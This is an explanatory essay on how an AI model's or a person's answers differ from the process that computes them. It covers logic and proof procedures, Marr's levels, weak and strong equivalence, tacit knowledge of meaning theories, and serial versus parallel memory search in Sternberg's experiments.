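# Logical models of behaviour and models of internal computation in interpreting AI reasoning

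## What a system answers and how it computes the answer

A logic is a theory of which conclusions follow from which premises. Philosophers and mathematicians built logics to study valid argument. Psychologists later used them to describe how people reason, and computer scientists now use them to describe programs and neural networks. A logic can fit every answer a reasoner gives without explaining how the reasoner reaches those answers, because many different processes can produce the same answers. Two processes that agree on every problem tried so far may give different answers to the next one, so someone who knows how an AI model computes its answers knows more about its future answers than someone who knows only that its answers so far fit a logic.

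### What follows, and how to find out

*What is Cognitive Science?*, a set of 1998 class notes by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, gives an example of what logicians mean by "follows". If John is married to Mary or to Susan, and he is not married to Susan, then he is married to Mary. The same inference works for any two statements P and Q: P or Q, not Q, therefore P. Propositional logic studies inferences of this kind, which depend on words such as "or", "not" and "if … then" that join or negate whole statements.

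A consequence relation is the set of all pairs of premises and conclusion that are valid in a given logic. In classical propositional logic, a pair is valid if every assignment of true and false to the sentence letters that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. Logicians write Γ ⊨ φ to say that the conclusion φ follows from the premises Γ in this sense. The relation is only a set, so it has no steps, memory or running time. These belong to a proof procedure, which is a step-by-step method for deciding whether a pair is in the set, or for deriving conclusions that follow from given premises.

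Take five rules, where A → B reads "if A, then B":

A → B, B → C, C → D, A → E, A → F

Suppose that A is true. Does D follow?

The most laborious way to find out is to write a truth table, cross out every row in which A or one of the five rules is false, and check whether D is true in every row that remains. Six letters, each true or false, give 2⁶ = 64 rows. Only the row with all six letters true remains, because A forces B, E and F to be true, B forces C, and C forces D. D is true in that row, so the answer is yes.

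Forward chaining starts from the premise and applies any rule whose left side it has already established. From A it derives B, E and F, from B it derives C, and from C it derives D. If it runs until no rule yields anything new, it makes five derivations, in the order B, E, F, C, D. The answer is yes because D is among the statements derived.

Backward chaining starts from the question and looks for a rule that ends in D. Only C → D does, so C becomes the new goal. The rule B → C then makes B the goal, and A → B makes A the goal. Since A is the premise, the search answers yes after setting three goals, without reaching E or F.

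With the same five rules, there are thirty questions of the form "Does Y follow from X?", where X and Y are different letters. The answer is yes for eight of them (all five that start from A, the two from B to C and D, and the one from C to D) and no for the other twenty-two. All three procedures answer all thirty correctly. The classical consequence relation, restricted to these thirty questions, is therefore an exact description of each procedure's behaviour, meaning that it gives the same output as the procedure for every input in a stated range.

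Whether classical logic describes a procedure exactly depends on the stated range of questions. If the premise is "not D" and the question is whether "not A" follows, the truth table gives yes, because D would be true if A were. The two chaining procedures, as set out above, handle only plain letters, so they find no rule that applies and return no. Classical logic therefore still describes the truth table exactly on this wider range, but no longer describes the chaining procedures exactly.

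The philosopher David Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses a numerical case, taken from Flanagan, that makes the same point. A computer receives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and puts out 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. "Repeat the input" describes its behaviour exactly for inputs from one to five but fails at six. The formula (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n fits all six, because the product is zero until n reaches 6. No finite list of outputs rules out a similar departure from the pattern at a later input. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program computes a given function on every input, and Pylyshyn notes that they need a proof because tests reach only a finite subset. But the proof starts from the program, which someone who observes only the answers does not have.

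A logic therefore has the fairly modest job of specifying what needs to be explained. *Metalogic and the Psychology of Reasoning* (Lee, 1987) describes a logic of what reasoners are competent to do as a set of conditions on their inputs and outputs, which an algorithm then has to account for.

### The same answer at different cost

Changing the problem shows that the three procedures do very different amounts of work. The table below counts rows for the truth table, derived letters for forward chaining, and goals for backward chaining. Each change starts from the original five rules and adds a new letter, G.

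| Problem | Truth table: rows | Forward chaining: letters derived | Backward chaining: goals set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five rules | 64 | 5 | 3 |
| Add G, with no rule that mentions it | 128 | 5 | 3 |
| Add an irrelevant rule leaving A: A → G | 128 | 6 | 3 |
| Add a rule leading into D: G → D | 128 | 5 | 3 or 4 |

Adding any new letter doubles the truth table, even if the letter is irrelevant. Forward chaining to the end takes an extra step for every additional rule that starts from A, so it derives G along with everything else. Backward chaining ignores the rule from A to G, but extra rules that end in D can lengthen its search. Suppose the added rule is G → D instead, so that two rules end in D. The search is unchanged if it tries C first. If it tries G first, it finds that G is not a premise and that no rule leads to it, backs up, and then sets C, B and A as goals as before,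 making four goals in all.

Comparing the numbers across a row is a mistake, because the time needed to check a truth-table row or set a goal is unspecified. A fast machine might check 128 truth-table rows before a slow one derives a single letter. The procedures can be distinguished by how the numbers in each column change from one problem to the next. Pylyshyn calls this kind of comparison relative complexity evidence. The investigator changes some property of the task and observes whether the time taken changes with it. The absolute time hardly matters, because it includes factors such as the finger strength of the person pressing the button.

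### Marr's three levels

The standard vocabulary for separating a task from a method comes from vision research. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*, David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

Marr's top level of analysis, computational theory, covers what a device does and why. A cash register adds, and addition maps the pair (3, 4) to 7 whether the numbers are written in binary, Arabic or Roman numerals. The register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price.

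Marr says it is a theorem that these four conditions define addition, but that is slightly too strong. A register that rolls over to zero at 1,000 also meets them, and it agrees with ordinary addition on every bill that totals less than 1,000. So even a careful statement of what a device computes has to specify the range of numbers it applies to.

The middle level is representation and algorithm. A designer has to choose how to write the numbers down and then how to combine them, such as by adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The representation affects which properties are easy to see. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of two are hard, while the reverse is true in binary. In the A-to-F problem, filing rules under their left sides suits forward chaining, because one lookup finds what A leads to, while filing them under their right sides suits backward chaining.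 Marr adds that even with the representation fixed, there are usually several possible algorithms, and one may be serial and another parallel.

The bottom level is the physical device. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a tic-tac-toe machine that Hillis and Silverman built from Tinkertoy, a children's construction set.

A consequence relation is at the top level of Marr's scheme, and truth tables and the two kinds of chaining are at the middle level. The consequence relation fits only partly, because Marr also wanted the top level to include an argument for why the computation suits the task. A logic fitted to a system's answers describes what the system computes but doesn't provide that argument.

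Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so a choice at one leaves much open at the next. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for stereo vision, the matching of the images from the two eyes, based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm and not the first. According to Marr, experiments could distinguish the two because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they run short of information or reach the limits of their performance, even though they may agree on ordinary cases.

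### Weak and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn applies the same distinction to theories. A theory is weakly equivalent to the person or system it models if it accounts only for the input–output behaviour seen in the laboratory. It is strongly equivalent if it also correctly gives the algorithm that produces that behaviour. In his example from the class notes, a computer that adds in binary gives the same sums as a schoolchild but does not model how the child gets them.

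Buller defines two procedures as strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and, for any system that can run both, each intermediate state S in the first has exactly one counterpart f(S) in the second, and whenever the first goes from S₁ to S₂, the second goes from f(S₁) to f(S₂). By this definition, forward chaining that derives one letter at a time is only weakly equivalent to backward chaining on the thirty questions. To get D from A, forward chaining passes through five derivations and backward chaining through three goals, so their states can't be paired one to one.

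Flanagan thought that the difference often does not matter if the answers are the same. In his example, the programmer reveals that the computer ends each calculation by adding 2n − n, where the formula above adds n. Flanagan thought it was too demanding to require that an explanation describe the real routine, and that any functionally equivalent description consistent with the evidence should count. Buller replies that the two formulas, taken as claims about the computer, contradict each other, because a machine that doubles n and then subtracts n passes through states that a machine adding n never enters. At most one of the claims is true. He also rejects choosing between them by simplicity, since there is no guarantee that brains use the simplest procedure available. Buller seems to be right, at least for anyone who wants to know what happens when the machine breaks or gets an unusual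 input. Flanagan's looser standard is enough for predicting the next output within the tested range.

Buller's definition leaves open what counts as one state. Pylyshyn's *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*, argues that there is "no neutral way to describe a cognitive process", because every algorithm presupposes a set of basic operations, which he calls the functional architecture. "Find the rules that start with A" is a single step on a machine that can fetch an item by its name, but takes many steps on a machine that stores everything as one long string of symbols. A description can also be too coarse. "Derive everything that follows from A" accurately describes forward chaining but treats the whole process as one operation. For Pylyshyn, a strongly equivalent model must be detailed enough that no further representational states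 lie between one step and the next, and he admits that there is no sure test for having reached that level. Although evidence of a hidden intermediate state proves that an operation is not basic, failure to find one does little to show that it is.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is the system's answers. If two theories predict the same answers, more of those answers cannot show which theory is right, but mistakes can be surprisingly informative. *Constraining Functional Architecture* describes BUGGY, a model that Brown and Burton built using only children's subtraction errors. To explain what looked like random, silly mistakes, they had to posit many detailed sub-steps and rules. A system that makes no errors in the tested range does not provide this kind of evidence.

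Response times can be evidence of how a system computes its answers, even when every answer is right. If a calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large numbers as fast as small ones, it is probably using different kinds of method for the two tasks. If it is especially quick with the logarithm of 1, someone may have stored that answer in advance. These inferences depend on the assumption that more steps take more time. Buller doubts that researchers can make this assumption without justifying it. He argues that timing can decide between computational theories only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. Presumably, the worry is that if the same step could be a different type of physical event on each occasion, there would be no reason to expect it to take the same time twice.

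Timing also can't always distinguish a process that takes one step at a time from one that takes several at once. In the A-to-F problem, forward chaining has so far derived one letter at a time. If it instead applies every available rule at once, in rounds, the first round yields B, E and F, the second yields C and the third yields D. The number of rounds is then three, the same as the number of goals in the backward search. The irrelevant rule A → G, which separated the two procedures in the table, no longer helps, because G is derived in the first round and the count stays at three. If a round takes about as long as a goal, the two processes answer at about the same time. Their states can even be paired off on this one question, so Buller's mapping means little unless it holds across the whole range of inputs. Psychologists have encountered a closely related problem, serial–parallel mimicry,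 in which models of one-at-a-time and all-at-once processing predict the same reaction times.

Asking whether D follows from E breaks the tie. No rule starts from E, so forward chaining stops at once, while the backward search sets C, B and A as goals before it stops. But a forward process that always waits three rounds before answering no would take just as long, and the experimenter would need yet another question. Timing data can rule out particular combinations of a procedure and assumptions about its speed, though it is much less clear whether they can rule out a procedure altogether.

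The order in which a system produces its outputs gives a more direct view of how it computes. If a system prints each letter as it deals with it, B, E, F, C, D looks like forward chaining and C, B, A looks like backward chaining. The nearest equivalent with people is to have them think aloud while they solve a problem. Pylyshyn values such protocols for the intermediate states they can reveal, but warns that people leave steps out and sometimes offer a tidy justification afterwards. The order of an output may also come from something other than the system's machinery. In the class notes, he imagines a box that emits electrical blips. When a double blip and a single blip occur side by side, the double one comes first, except after one particular pattern, when the single one does. An observer could model this perfectly and learn almost nothing about the box, because the box is sending English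 words in Morse code and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent German instead, the pattern would disappear even though the wiring was the same.

The fourth kind is intervention on the internal states, which can distinguish two systems even when their answers and timing are identical. Suppose we ask each system again whether D follows from E, but first switch on the internal state that stands for B. In a forward chainer, that state means "B is established", so the system goes on to derive C and D, and its answer changes from no to yes. In a backward chainer, it means "B is a goal". The search would have set that goal anyway and still finds no route to E, so the answer stays no.

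Psychologists have seldom been able to change a person's internal states directly. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* lists the evidence they use as relative complexity, errors, intermediate states and cognitive penetrability. The test for cognitive penetrability manipulates the person from outside, to see whether a pattern of behaviour shifts when their beliefs do. In an artificial network, a researcher can overwrite any internal number and run the computation again. The hard part is to find the state that represents B, if there is one, and to show that changes to it match changes to a variable in the proposed algorithm. Researchers call this match causal abstraction.

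### The vocabulary of transformers

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that virtually all modern language models use a single design, the transformer. A transformer is a neural network with many layers, and the most common kind learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

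A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists and passes them to the next layer. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head working at one token assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings in information mainly from those with large weights. A transformer has to move information this way to link "A → B" with "B → C" elsewhere in a prompt.

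A standard transformer sends every token through the same stack of layers, whether the problem is easy or hard, so the time for a single token has little in common with a person's reaction time. The number of tokens the model writes does vary. Many current models write out working before they give an answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A model asked the question about D might write that A gives B, B gives C and C gives D, and then answer yes. This trace follows the order of forward chaining, but the layers that produced it may have worked back from D, or in a way unlike any of the procedures above. Separate evidence is therefore needed to establish a trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it describes the computation behind the answer.

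## A language of one hundred sentences

Two grammars can allow exactly the same sentences, and since the 1960s philosophers and linguists have argued over whether a speaker can have one of them in mind and not the other. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) distinguished rules that fit behaviour, meaning that they describe it truly, from rules that guide it, meaning that they help cause it. For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. He imagined two systems of English grammar that allow the same infinite set of sentences, an old-fashioned one based on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first system, boys at another learn it by the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit what every boy says, but each guides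 only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, though neither guides it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky held that native speakers do follow rules, though unconsciously, so one of two such grammars can be right and the other wrong. Quine granted that speakers must have some habit of building sentences out of parts, since their repertoire is infinite, but he questioned how anyone could tell which habit it is. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Linguists can't find out which division is real by asking native speakers, because the linguists themselves don't yet know what the question means. Quine wanted the claim to connect with something speakers are disposed to do beyond accepting and rejecting sentences, such as drawing some inferences and not others. Otherwise the rules might be like the equations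 in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, which correctly describe a cyclist rounding a corner even though she doesn't need to know them.

Chomsky replied that Quine asked more of linguistics than anyone asks of other sciences. Evidence always leaves room for more than one theory, and linguists can use any evidence they find, including facts about other languages. In *Language and interpretation* (2000), he objects to philosophers who begin from a fixed idea of how a field linguist does or should study a language. David King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine adequately, but argues that he did not. Chomsky's reply seems to show that the question has an answer, but it leaves open which evidence would favour one grammar over another that allows the same sentences.

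### Three theories, one set of meanings

The British philosopher Gareth Evans (1981) worked on the corresponding problem for meaning in *Reply*, a paper on semantic theory and tacit knowledge. He used a language small enough to write out in full, with ten names (a to j) and ten predicates (F to O). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so the language has 100 sentences.

A theory of meaning for this language starts from axioms and derives, for each sentence, a theorem that gives the condition under which the sentence is true. The debate over Evans's example compares three such theories. T1 is a plain list of a hundred axioms, which begins:

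- "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- "Fb" is true if and only if Harry is bald.
- "Ga" is true if and only if John is happy.

T2 has twenty-one axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them. Among them are:

- "a" denotes John.
- An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence that joins a predicate to a name is true if and only if the object that the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

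T3 keeps the ten axioms for names but has no separate rule of combination. Each predicate axiom contains its own copy of the rule, which brings the total to twenty:

- "a" denotes John.
- A sentence that joins "F" to a name is true if and only if the object that the name denotes is bald.

T1 lists the meaning of "Fa" directly. In T2, the rule of combination gives "'Fa' is true if and only if the object that 'a' denotes satisfies 'F'". The axiom for "a" turns this into "if and only if John satisfies 'F'", and the axiom for "F" turns that into "if and only if John is bald". T3 needs only two steps, first giving "if and only if the object that 'a' denotes is bald" and then "if and only if John is bald". The same derivations work for every other name and predicate, so the three theories have the same hundred theorems, and a speaker who gets all hundred sentences right fits all three.

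Because the language has only a hundred sentences, a person could easily memorize them one by one, and T1 might then be the true account of how that person understands them. A theory like T1 could not explain how people understand English, because nobody could store an endless list of sentences.

### Tacit knowledge as a causal structure

Evans did not think that speakers believe the axioms of T2 in the ordinary sense. Crispin Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) explains why with the example of a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from their family, feed it to an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance, depending on what else they believe and want. The rat only avoids the food, so calling its state a belief adds nothing to saying that the food once made it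 ill and that it now stays away. A speaker's grasp of the axiom "'a' denotes John" is equally limited, because the speaker uses it only to work out what sentences containing "a" mean.

Evans instead treated tacit knowledge of a theory as a set of dispositions. On the definition that Wright quotes, a speaker tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if and only if they have a certain disposition for every predicate P and property φ. If they tacitly know that an object satisfies P if and only if it is φ, and they hear P joined to "a", they will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John is φ. Similarly, a speaker tacitly knows the axiom for "F" if, on hearing "F" joined to a name that they tacitly know to denote x, they judge that the utterance is true if and only if x is bald.

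A speaker who has memorized T1 makes all the same judgements, so Evans added that he meant "disposition" in a "full-blooded" sense, as an underlying state that causes the behaviour. Under T1, the speaker has a hundred such states, one for each sentence, while under T2 the speaker has twenty, one for each word. Two of these twenty states explain the reaction to any one sentence, and each state helps to explain the reactions to ten sentences. A speaker tacitly knows the theory whose structure matches the causal structure of the speaker's underlying states.

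### Evidence from learning and damage

Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's brain would decide between the theories, but that behaviour could provide strong evidence well before that. One kind of evidence comes from learning. Suppose a speaker knows every word except the name "j", and then learns what "Fj" means. If there is one state for each word, the speaker now has a state for "j" and can understand "Gj", "Hj" and the other seven sentences containing it without having heard them. The speaker has learned only "Fj" if there is one state for each sentence. With one state for each word, a beginner who can already tell names from predicates could in principle learn ten sentences that use each word once, such as "Fa", "Gb" and "Hc", and then understand the other ninety.

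The other kind of evidence comes from forgetting, disease or injury. A speaker who loses the state for "a" loses the ten sentences that contain it, and one who loses the states for both "a" and "F" loses nineteen, since "Fa" contains both. If the speaker had memorized a list of sentences instead, we would not expect the losses to group by word. If ten entries vanished from the list at random, the chance that all ten would share a word is about one in a trillion.

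This is behavioural evidence, as Quine had demanded, but a speaker provides it only while gaining or losing an ability. Learning is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people may learn a language in one way and then use it in another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares knowledge needed only for learning a language to training wheels on a bicycle. A learner could work out the meaning of "Gj" from its parts on first hearing it, then store the result as a separate item and look it up from then on.

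### Revision and the mirror constraint

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning? (2020)*, a philosophy blog post, describes a case found by the philosopher Martin Davies in which damage is misleading too. A speaker stores the hundred entries of T1 in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The cells need two kinds of nutrient to survive, one supplied row by row and the other column by column. If the supply to the "a" row fails, the speaker loses exactly the ten sentences that contain "a". T2 predicts this pattern of loss, although the speaker has only a list. The speaker's understanding of all ten sentences also depends on a single cause, the supply line, so the case threatens Evans's criterion as well as the evidence for it.

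According to Davies, the problem is that the grid's causal structure is not sensitive to the information in the cells. A nutrient line keeps a cell alive whatever the cell contains. He therefore added evidence from revision. Suppose the speaker discovers that "Fa" is really about Jim, not John. If one state carries the information that "a" denotes John, correcting that state changes the meaning of all ten "a" sentences together. In the grid, the correction changes one cell and leaves the other nine "a" sentences about John.

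How a speaker revises meanings can also distinguish T2 from T3, which the learning and loss of single words cannot do. In T2, one axiom governs every combination of predicate and name, while T3 has ten separate versions of the rule. Suppose the speaker learns that "Fa" is true if and only if John used to be bald. If the speaker then takes "Gb" to mean that Harry used to be happy, and shifts all the other sentences into the past as well, the natural explanation is that a single state governs how the speaker combines predicates and names. A speaker with the structure of T3 would have to make ten separate changes. But if only the ten "F" sentences shift, the evidence fits both theories, because a speaker with the structure of T2 might have revised the axiom for "F" and left the rule alone.

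| A single change in the speaker | T1: sentences affected | T2: sentences affected | T3: sentences affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns one sentence with a new name, knowing all the predicates | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Loses one state for a word (in T1, for a sentence) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Corrects what a name denotes (in T1, in one sentence) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Corrects one rule of combination (in T1, one sentence) | 1 | 100 | 10 |

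Davies's general requirement, the mirror constraint, is that the structure of derivations in a theory of meaning must mirror the causal structure of the speaker's ability. If the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, a single state of the speaker must help explain the speaker's understanding of each one. The constraint is weaker than strong equivalence because it concerns shared causes and does not fix the order of the steps.

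*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that patterns of revision show how a speaker understands sentences, and asks why there should be no equivalent of the nutrient story for revision. One is easy to construct. Suppose a speaker keeps the full list and, on learning that "a" denotes Jim, replaces "John" with "Jim" throughout. All ten sentences containing "a" change together, yet the speaker still understands each one by looking up a separate entry. This speaker does not satisfy the mirror constraint for T2, so the example does not refute the constraint. It does show that we cannot infer from a pattern of revision how the speaker understands sentences between revisions. A more direct test would be to alter the supposed state for "a" while the speaker is interpreting a sentence.

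### Wright's objections

Wright agrees that data on learning and loss would be highly significant, but he denies that they favour T2. One could keep the list T1 and add causal claims, for example that a single brain state plays a part in understanding every sentence that contains "a". The combined account would cover the same data without saying that "a" denotes anything. On this view, the evidence shows that the speaker is sensitive to the sentences' syntax, in the sense of which words they contain, but gives no reason to credit the speaker with axioms about reference. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Alexander Miller replied that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if the constraints on it ensure that it yields meanings, whatever its axioms state.

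Wright's substitute, "a list plus shared causes", is true of both Davies's grid and a speaker who works out meanings from words, so it leaves out the difference in how the two respond to correction. Wright could add claims about revision, but he would then be saying that a state linked to "a" determines which person all ten sentences are about, which is close to saying that the state carries the denotation of "a".

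The objection still limits the criterion. Suppose everyone has exactly one birth certificate. A rival to T2 could say that "a" denotes John's birth certificate and that a certificate satisfies "F" if and only if its holder is bald. "Fa" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as under T2. The rival has twenty-one axioms arranged in the same way, so it predicts the same patterns of learning, loss and revision. Those patterns can show that the speaker has a separate state for "a" and what that state contributes to whole sentences, but not that T2's description of the contribution is the only correct one.

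Wright also objects that T2 has twenty-one axioms, but Evans describes only twenty states. Anyone with the right dispositions for the names and predicates is already disposed to combine them correctly, so no separate state corresponds to the rule of combination, although T2 would be useless without it. This is a good objection to Evans's definitions, which fit the twenty axioms of T3 at least as well as they fit T2. It has less force against the mirror constraint, because the revision test allows for a possible state that corresponds to the rule.

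Wright also complains that the definitions are circular, since the definition for names mentions tacit knowledge of predicates and the definition for predicates mentions tacit knowledge of names. He accepts that this reflects how people ordinarily think about understanding a word, but says that a proper account of a disposition should specify what it is a disposition to do, and when. An investigator can avoid most of this difficulty by describing all the states together, through the judgements they jointly produce, so the circularity does little to limit the criterion.

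Wright's complaint about method concerns philosophers more than speakers. If Evans were right, theorists would need data on learning and loss before they could choose their grammatical categories. In practice, they adopted roughly the logician Gottlob Frege's categories and relied on their own intuitions about meaning. Wright concedes that this may show only that the right account had not yet influenced their work.

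A more serious limit is that Evans's criterion, like Buller's definition of strong equivalence, leaves open what counts as one state. The criterion depends on counting states, and Wright points out that it is unclear what Evans thought would make states the same or different. Wright also thinks Evans was wrong to treat neurophysiology as decisive, because we would use evidence about learning and loss to decide which neurophysiological theory to accept. A scan could not settle whether the speaker has twenty states or a hundred unless someone had already worked out what to count as one state.

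Wright's own proposal uses an analogy with homing pigeons. A theorist first writes a program that would get a device home using the cues that pigeons can sense, and then investigates how the birds embody it. The pigeons need not know the program. In the same way, a philosopher could devise a finite theory that derives a sentence's meaning from its structure, and leave it to science to find out how people embody the theory. Wright sees no reason why the states that embody it should correspond one to one with its axioms. Allowing for this is more realistic about brains, in which one state might serve several axioms or several states might together serve one. But T1, T2 and T3 are all finite programs that give the right meanings for the hundred sentences, and saying that a speaker embodies T2 and not T1 still requires some match between the parts of the program and the causes of the speaker's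 behaviour. Wright acknowledges that what it means for a system to "embody" information urgently needs clarifying.

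## Reaction times in memory search and sentence comprehension

Evans's evidence is available only when a speaker gains, loses or corrects an ability, whereas every timed response can provide evidence. From the 1960s, psychologists used response times to study how people search their memory and how they understand sentences. In both fields, the early results seemed to show that people work through a series of steps, but other researchers then described a different process that would produce the same response times.

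### Searching a short list

Suppose a person memorizes the digits 3, 8, 5 and 1 and then has to say whether 5 was among them. Logically, the question is whether the disjunction "the test digit is 3, or 8, or 5, or 1" is true. A disjunction is true if at least one of its parts is true, and this rule determines the correct answer for every list and every test digit. The rule does not specify whether to check the parts one at a time or together, or whether to stop at the first match.

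In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, the psychologist Saul Sternberg (1966) used response times to study how people search their memory. Eight students saw a series of one to six different digits, each for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they got a warning signal and then a test digit, and pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it had not. At each series length, the test digit had been in the series on half the trials. Each student did 144 test trials, with payoffs that rewarded speed as long as errors stayed rare, and the students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials.

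The average response time rose in a nearly straight line, from a base of about 397 milliseconds, by 38 milliseconds for each digit in memory. The line accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the averages. In a second experiment, six other students kept a set of one, two or four digits in mind through 60 practice trials and 120 test trials. The slope was again 38 milliseconds per digit, so practice with the same set had not made the search faster. Corbin and Marquer (2023), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, cite a range of 35 to 45 milliseconds from a 1975 review by Sternberg.

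Sternberg explained the line with a serial search, in which the person compares the test digit with one remembered digit after another. The fixed part of the time covers seeing the test digit, pulling the lever and anything else that does not depend on the length of the list. The slope is the time for one comparison, and it corresponds to a rate of 25 to 30 digits per second. That is about four times as fast as people can say digits silently, so the search is probably not the inner rehearsal that the students reported.

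He then compared yes answers with no answers. A serial search has to check all n digits before answering no, but it could answer yes as soon as it found a match. Since the match is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, a yes answer would then need (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average. Each additional digit would add only half a comparison, so if the slope for no was 38 milliseconds per digit, the slope for yes would be about 19. In the second experiment the two slopes differed by only 1.6 milliseconds, well within the margin of error. In the first, the slope for yes was 9.6 milliseconds steeper, whereas stopping early would have made it shallower. The difference arose mainly because students were unusually quick to say yes when the list had a single digit, and it was negligible for lists of two to six digits.

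Sternberg concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning that it runs to the end of the list even after finding a match. He pointed out that this can be faster than stopping early if it takes a long time to check whether a comparison has produced a match. Suppose a comparison takes 38 milliseconds and this check takes 100. With four digits, a search that checks after every comparison takes 2.5 × 138 = 345 milliseconds on average to find a match. A search that makes all four comparisons and then checks once takes 4 × 38 + 100 = 252 milliseconds.

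### A parallel search that takes the same time

Sternberg also considered a parallel search, which compares the test digit with all the remembered digits at once. If all the comparisons started and finished together, the length of the list would not affect reaction time, so his results exclude that version. A parallel search is harder to exclude if comparison times vary and the person answers when the slowest comparison ends, because the slowest of six usually takes longer than the slowest of two. But if the comparisons do not affect one another, there is a mathematical limit on how quickly the average time of the slowest comparison can rise as the list gets longer. Reaction times for "no" answers rose faster than this limit allows, and Sternberg took this as evidence against parallel comparisons with independent times.

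Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, points out that the argument does not apply to parallel searches in which the comparisons share a limited capacity. Several psychologists noticed this around 1970, and Townsend showed that serial and parallel models could each reproduce the other's relation between list length and response time.

This is easiest to see if we assume that comparison times follow an exponential distribution. A comparison with rate λ then takes 1/λ on average, and its chance of finishing in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has been running. When several comparisons run at once, their rates add, so the average wait until the first one finishes is 1 divided by the total rate.

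A serial search makes n comparisons in a row at rate λ, so it takes n/λ on average.

A parallel search can have the same total capacity λ and divide it equally among the digits it has not finished. With four digits, each comparison runs at rate λ/4. These rates add up to λ, so the average wait for the first comparison to finish is 1/λ. The search then divides its capacity among the other three, which run at λ/3 each. Their rates also add up to λ, so the next wait also averages 1/λ. The same is true of the last two waits, so the whole search takes 4/λ on average. With n digits the average is n/λ, as in the serial search.

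A parallel search with unlimited capacity runs every comparison at rate λ, however many there are. Four comparisons have a total rate of 4λ, so one of them finishes after 1/(4λ) on average. The next waits are 1/(3λ), 1/(2λ) and 1/λ, which gives (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/λ, or about 2.08/λ. The general formula is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/λ. If a single comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, the three searches take the following times, not counting the fixed part of the response:

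| Digits in memory | Serial | Parallel, shared capacity | Parallel, unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 76 ms | 57 ms |
| 4 | 152 ms | 152 ms | 79 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 228 ms | 93 ms |

Sternberg's data rule out the curve in the last column, which flattens as the list grows. They can't distinguish between the searches in the two columns before it, and more data of the same kind would not help, because in both searches the total time is the sum of n independent waits with rate λ. The times therefore have the same distribution as well as the same average.

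The equal slopes for yes and no answers don't distinguish a serial search from a shared-capacity search either. In a shared-capacity search, the matching digit is equally likely to finish in any position. If the search stopped at a match, it would therefore need (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 waits on average with four digits, the same as a serial search that stops at a match. The equal slopes are good evidence that the search is exhaustive, if comparisons are equally fast on yes and no trials, but they are no evidence that it is serial.

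These two searches are weakly equivalent even if response time counts as part of the output. They are not strongly equivalent, because halfway through a list the serial search has finished some digits and not started others, while the parallel search has started all of them. Townsend makes a similar point about cases where the equations for parallel models are a special case of those for serial models. A parallel machine "made out of wires, gears or neurons" does not become serial just because a serial equation fits its response times.

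Townsend also criticizes researchers who admit the ambiguity and then call the process serial because that seems simpler. With practice, extra items can come to add hardly any time to a search, which suggests parallel processing with ample capacity. Townsend thinks it is simpler to explain this by a parallel process whose capacity grew than by a switch from one kind of process to another. Neither side has persuaded the other. Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, a guide to a classroom version of the experiment, reports that Sternberg reviewed fifty years of evidence in 2016 and still found a serial, exhaustive search the best explanation. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They advise considering whether a process is serial or parallel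 together with when it stops, whether its parts affect one another, and how much capacity it has.

### Slowing two parts of a task

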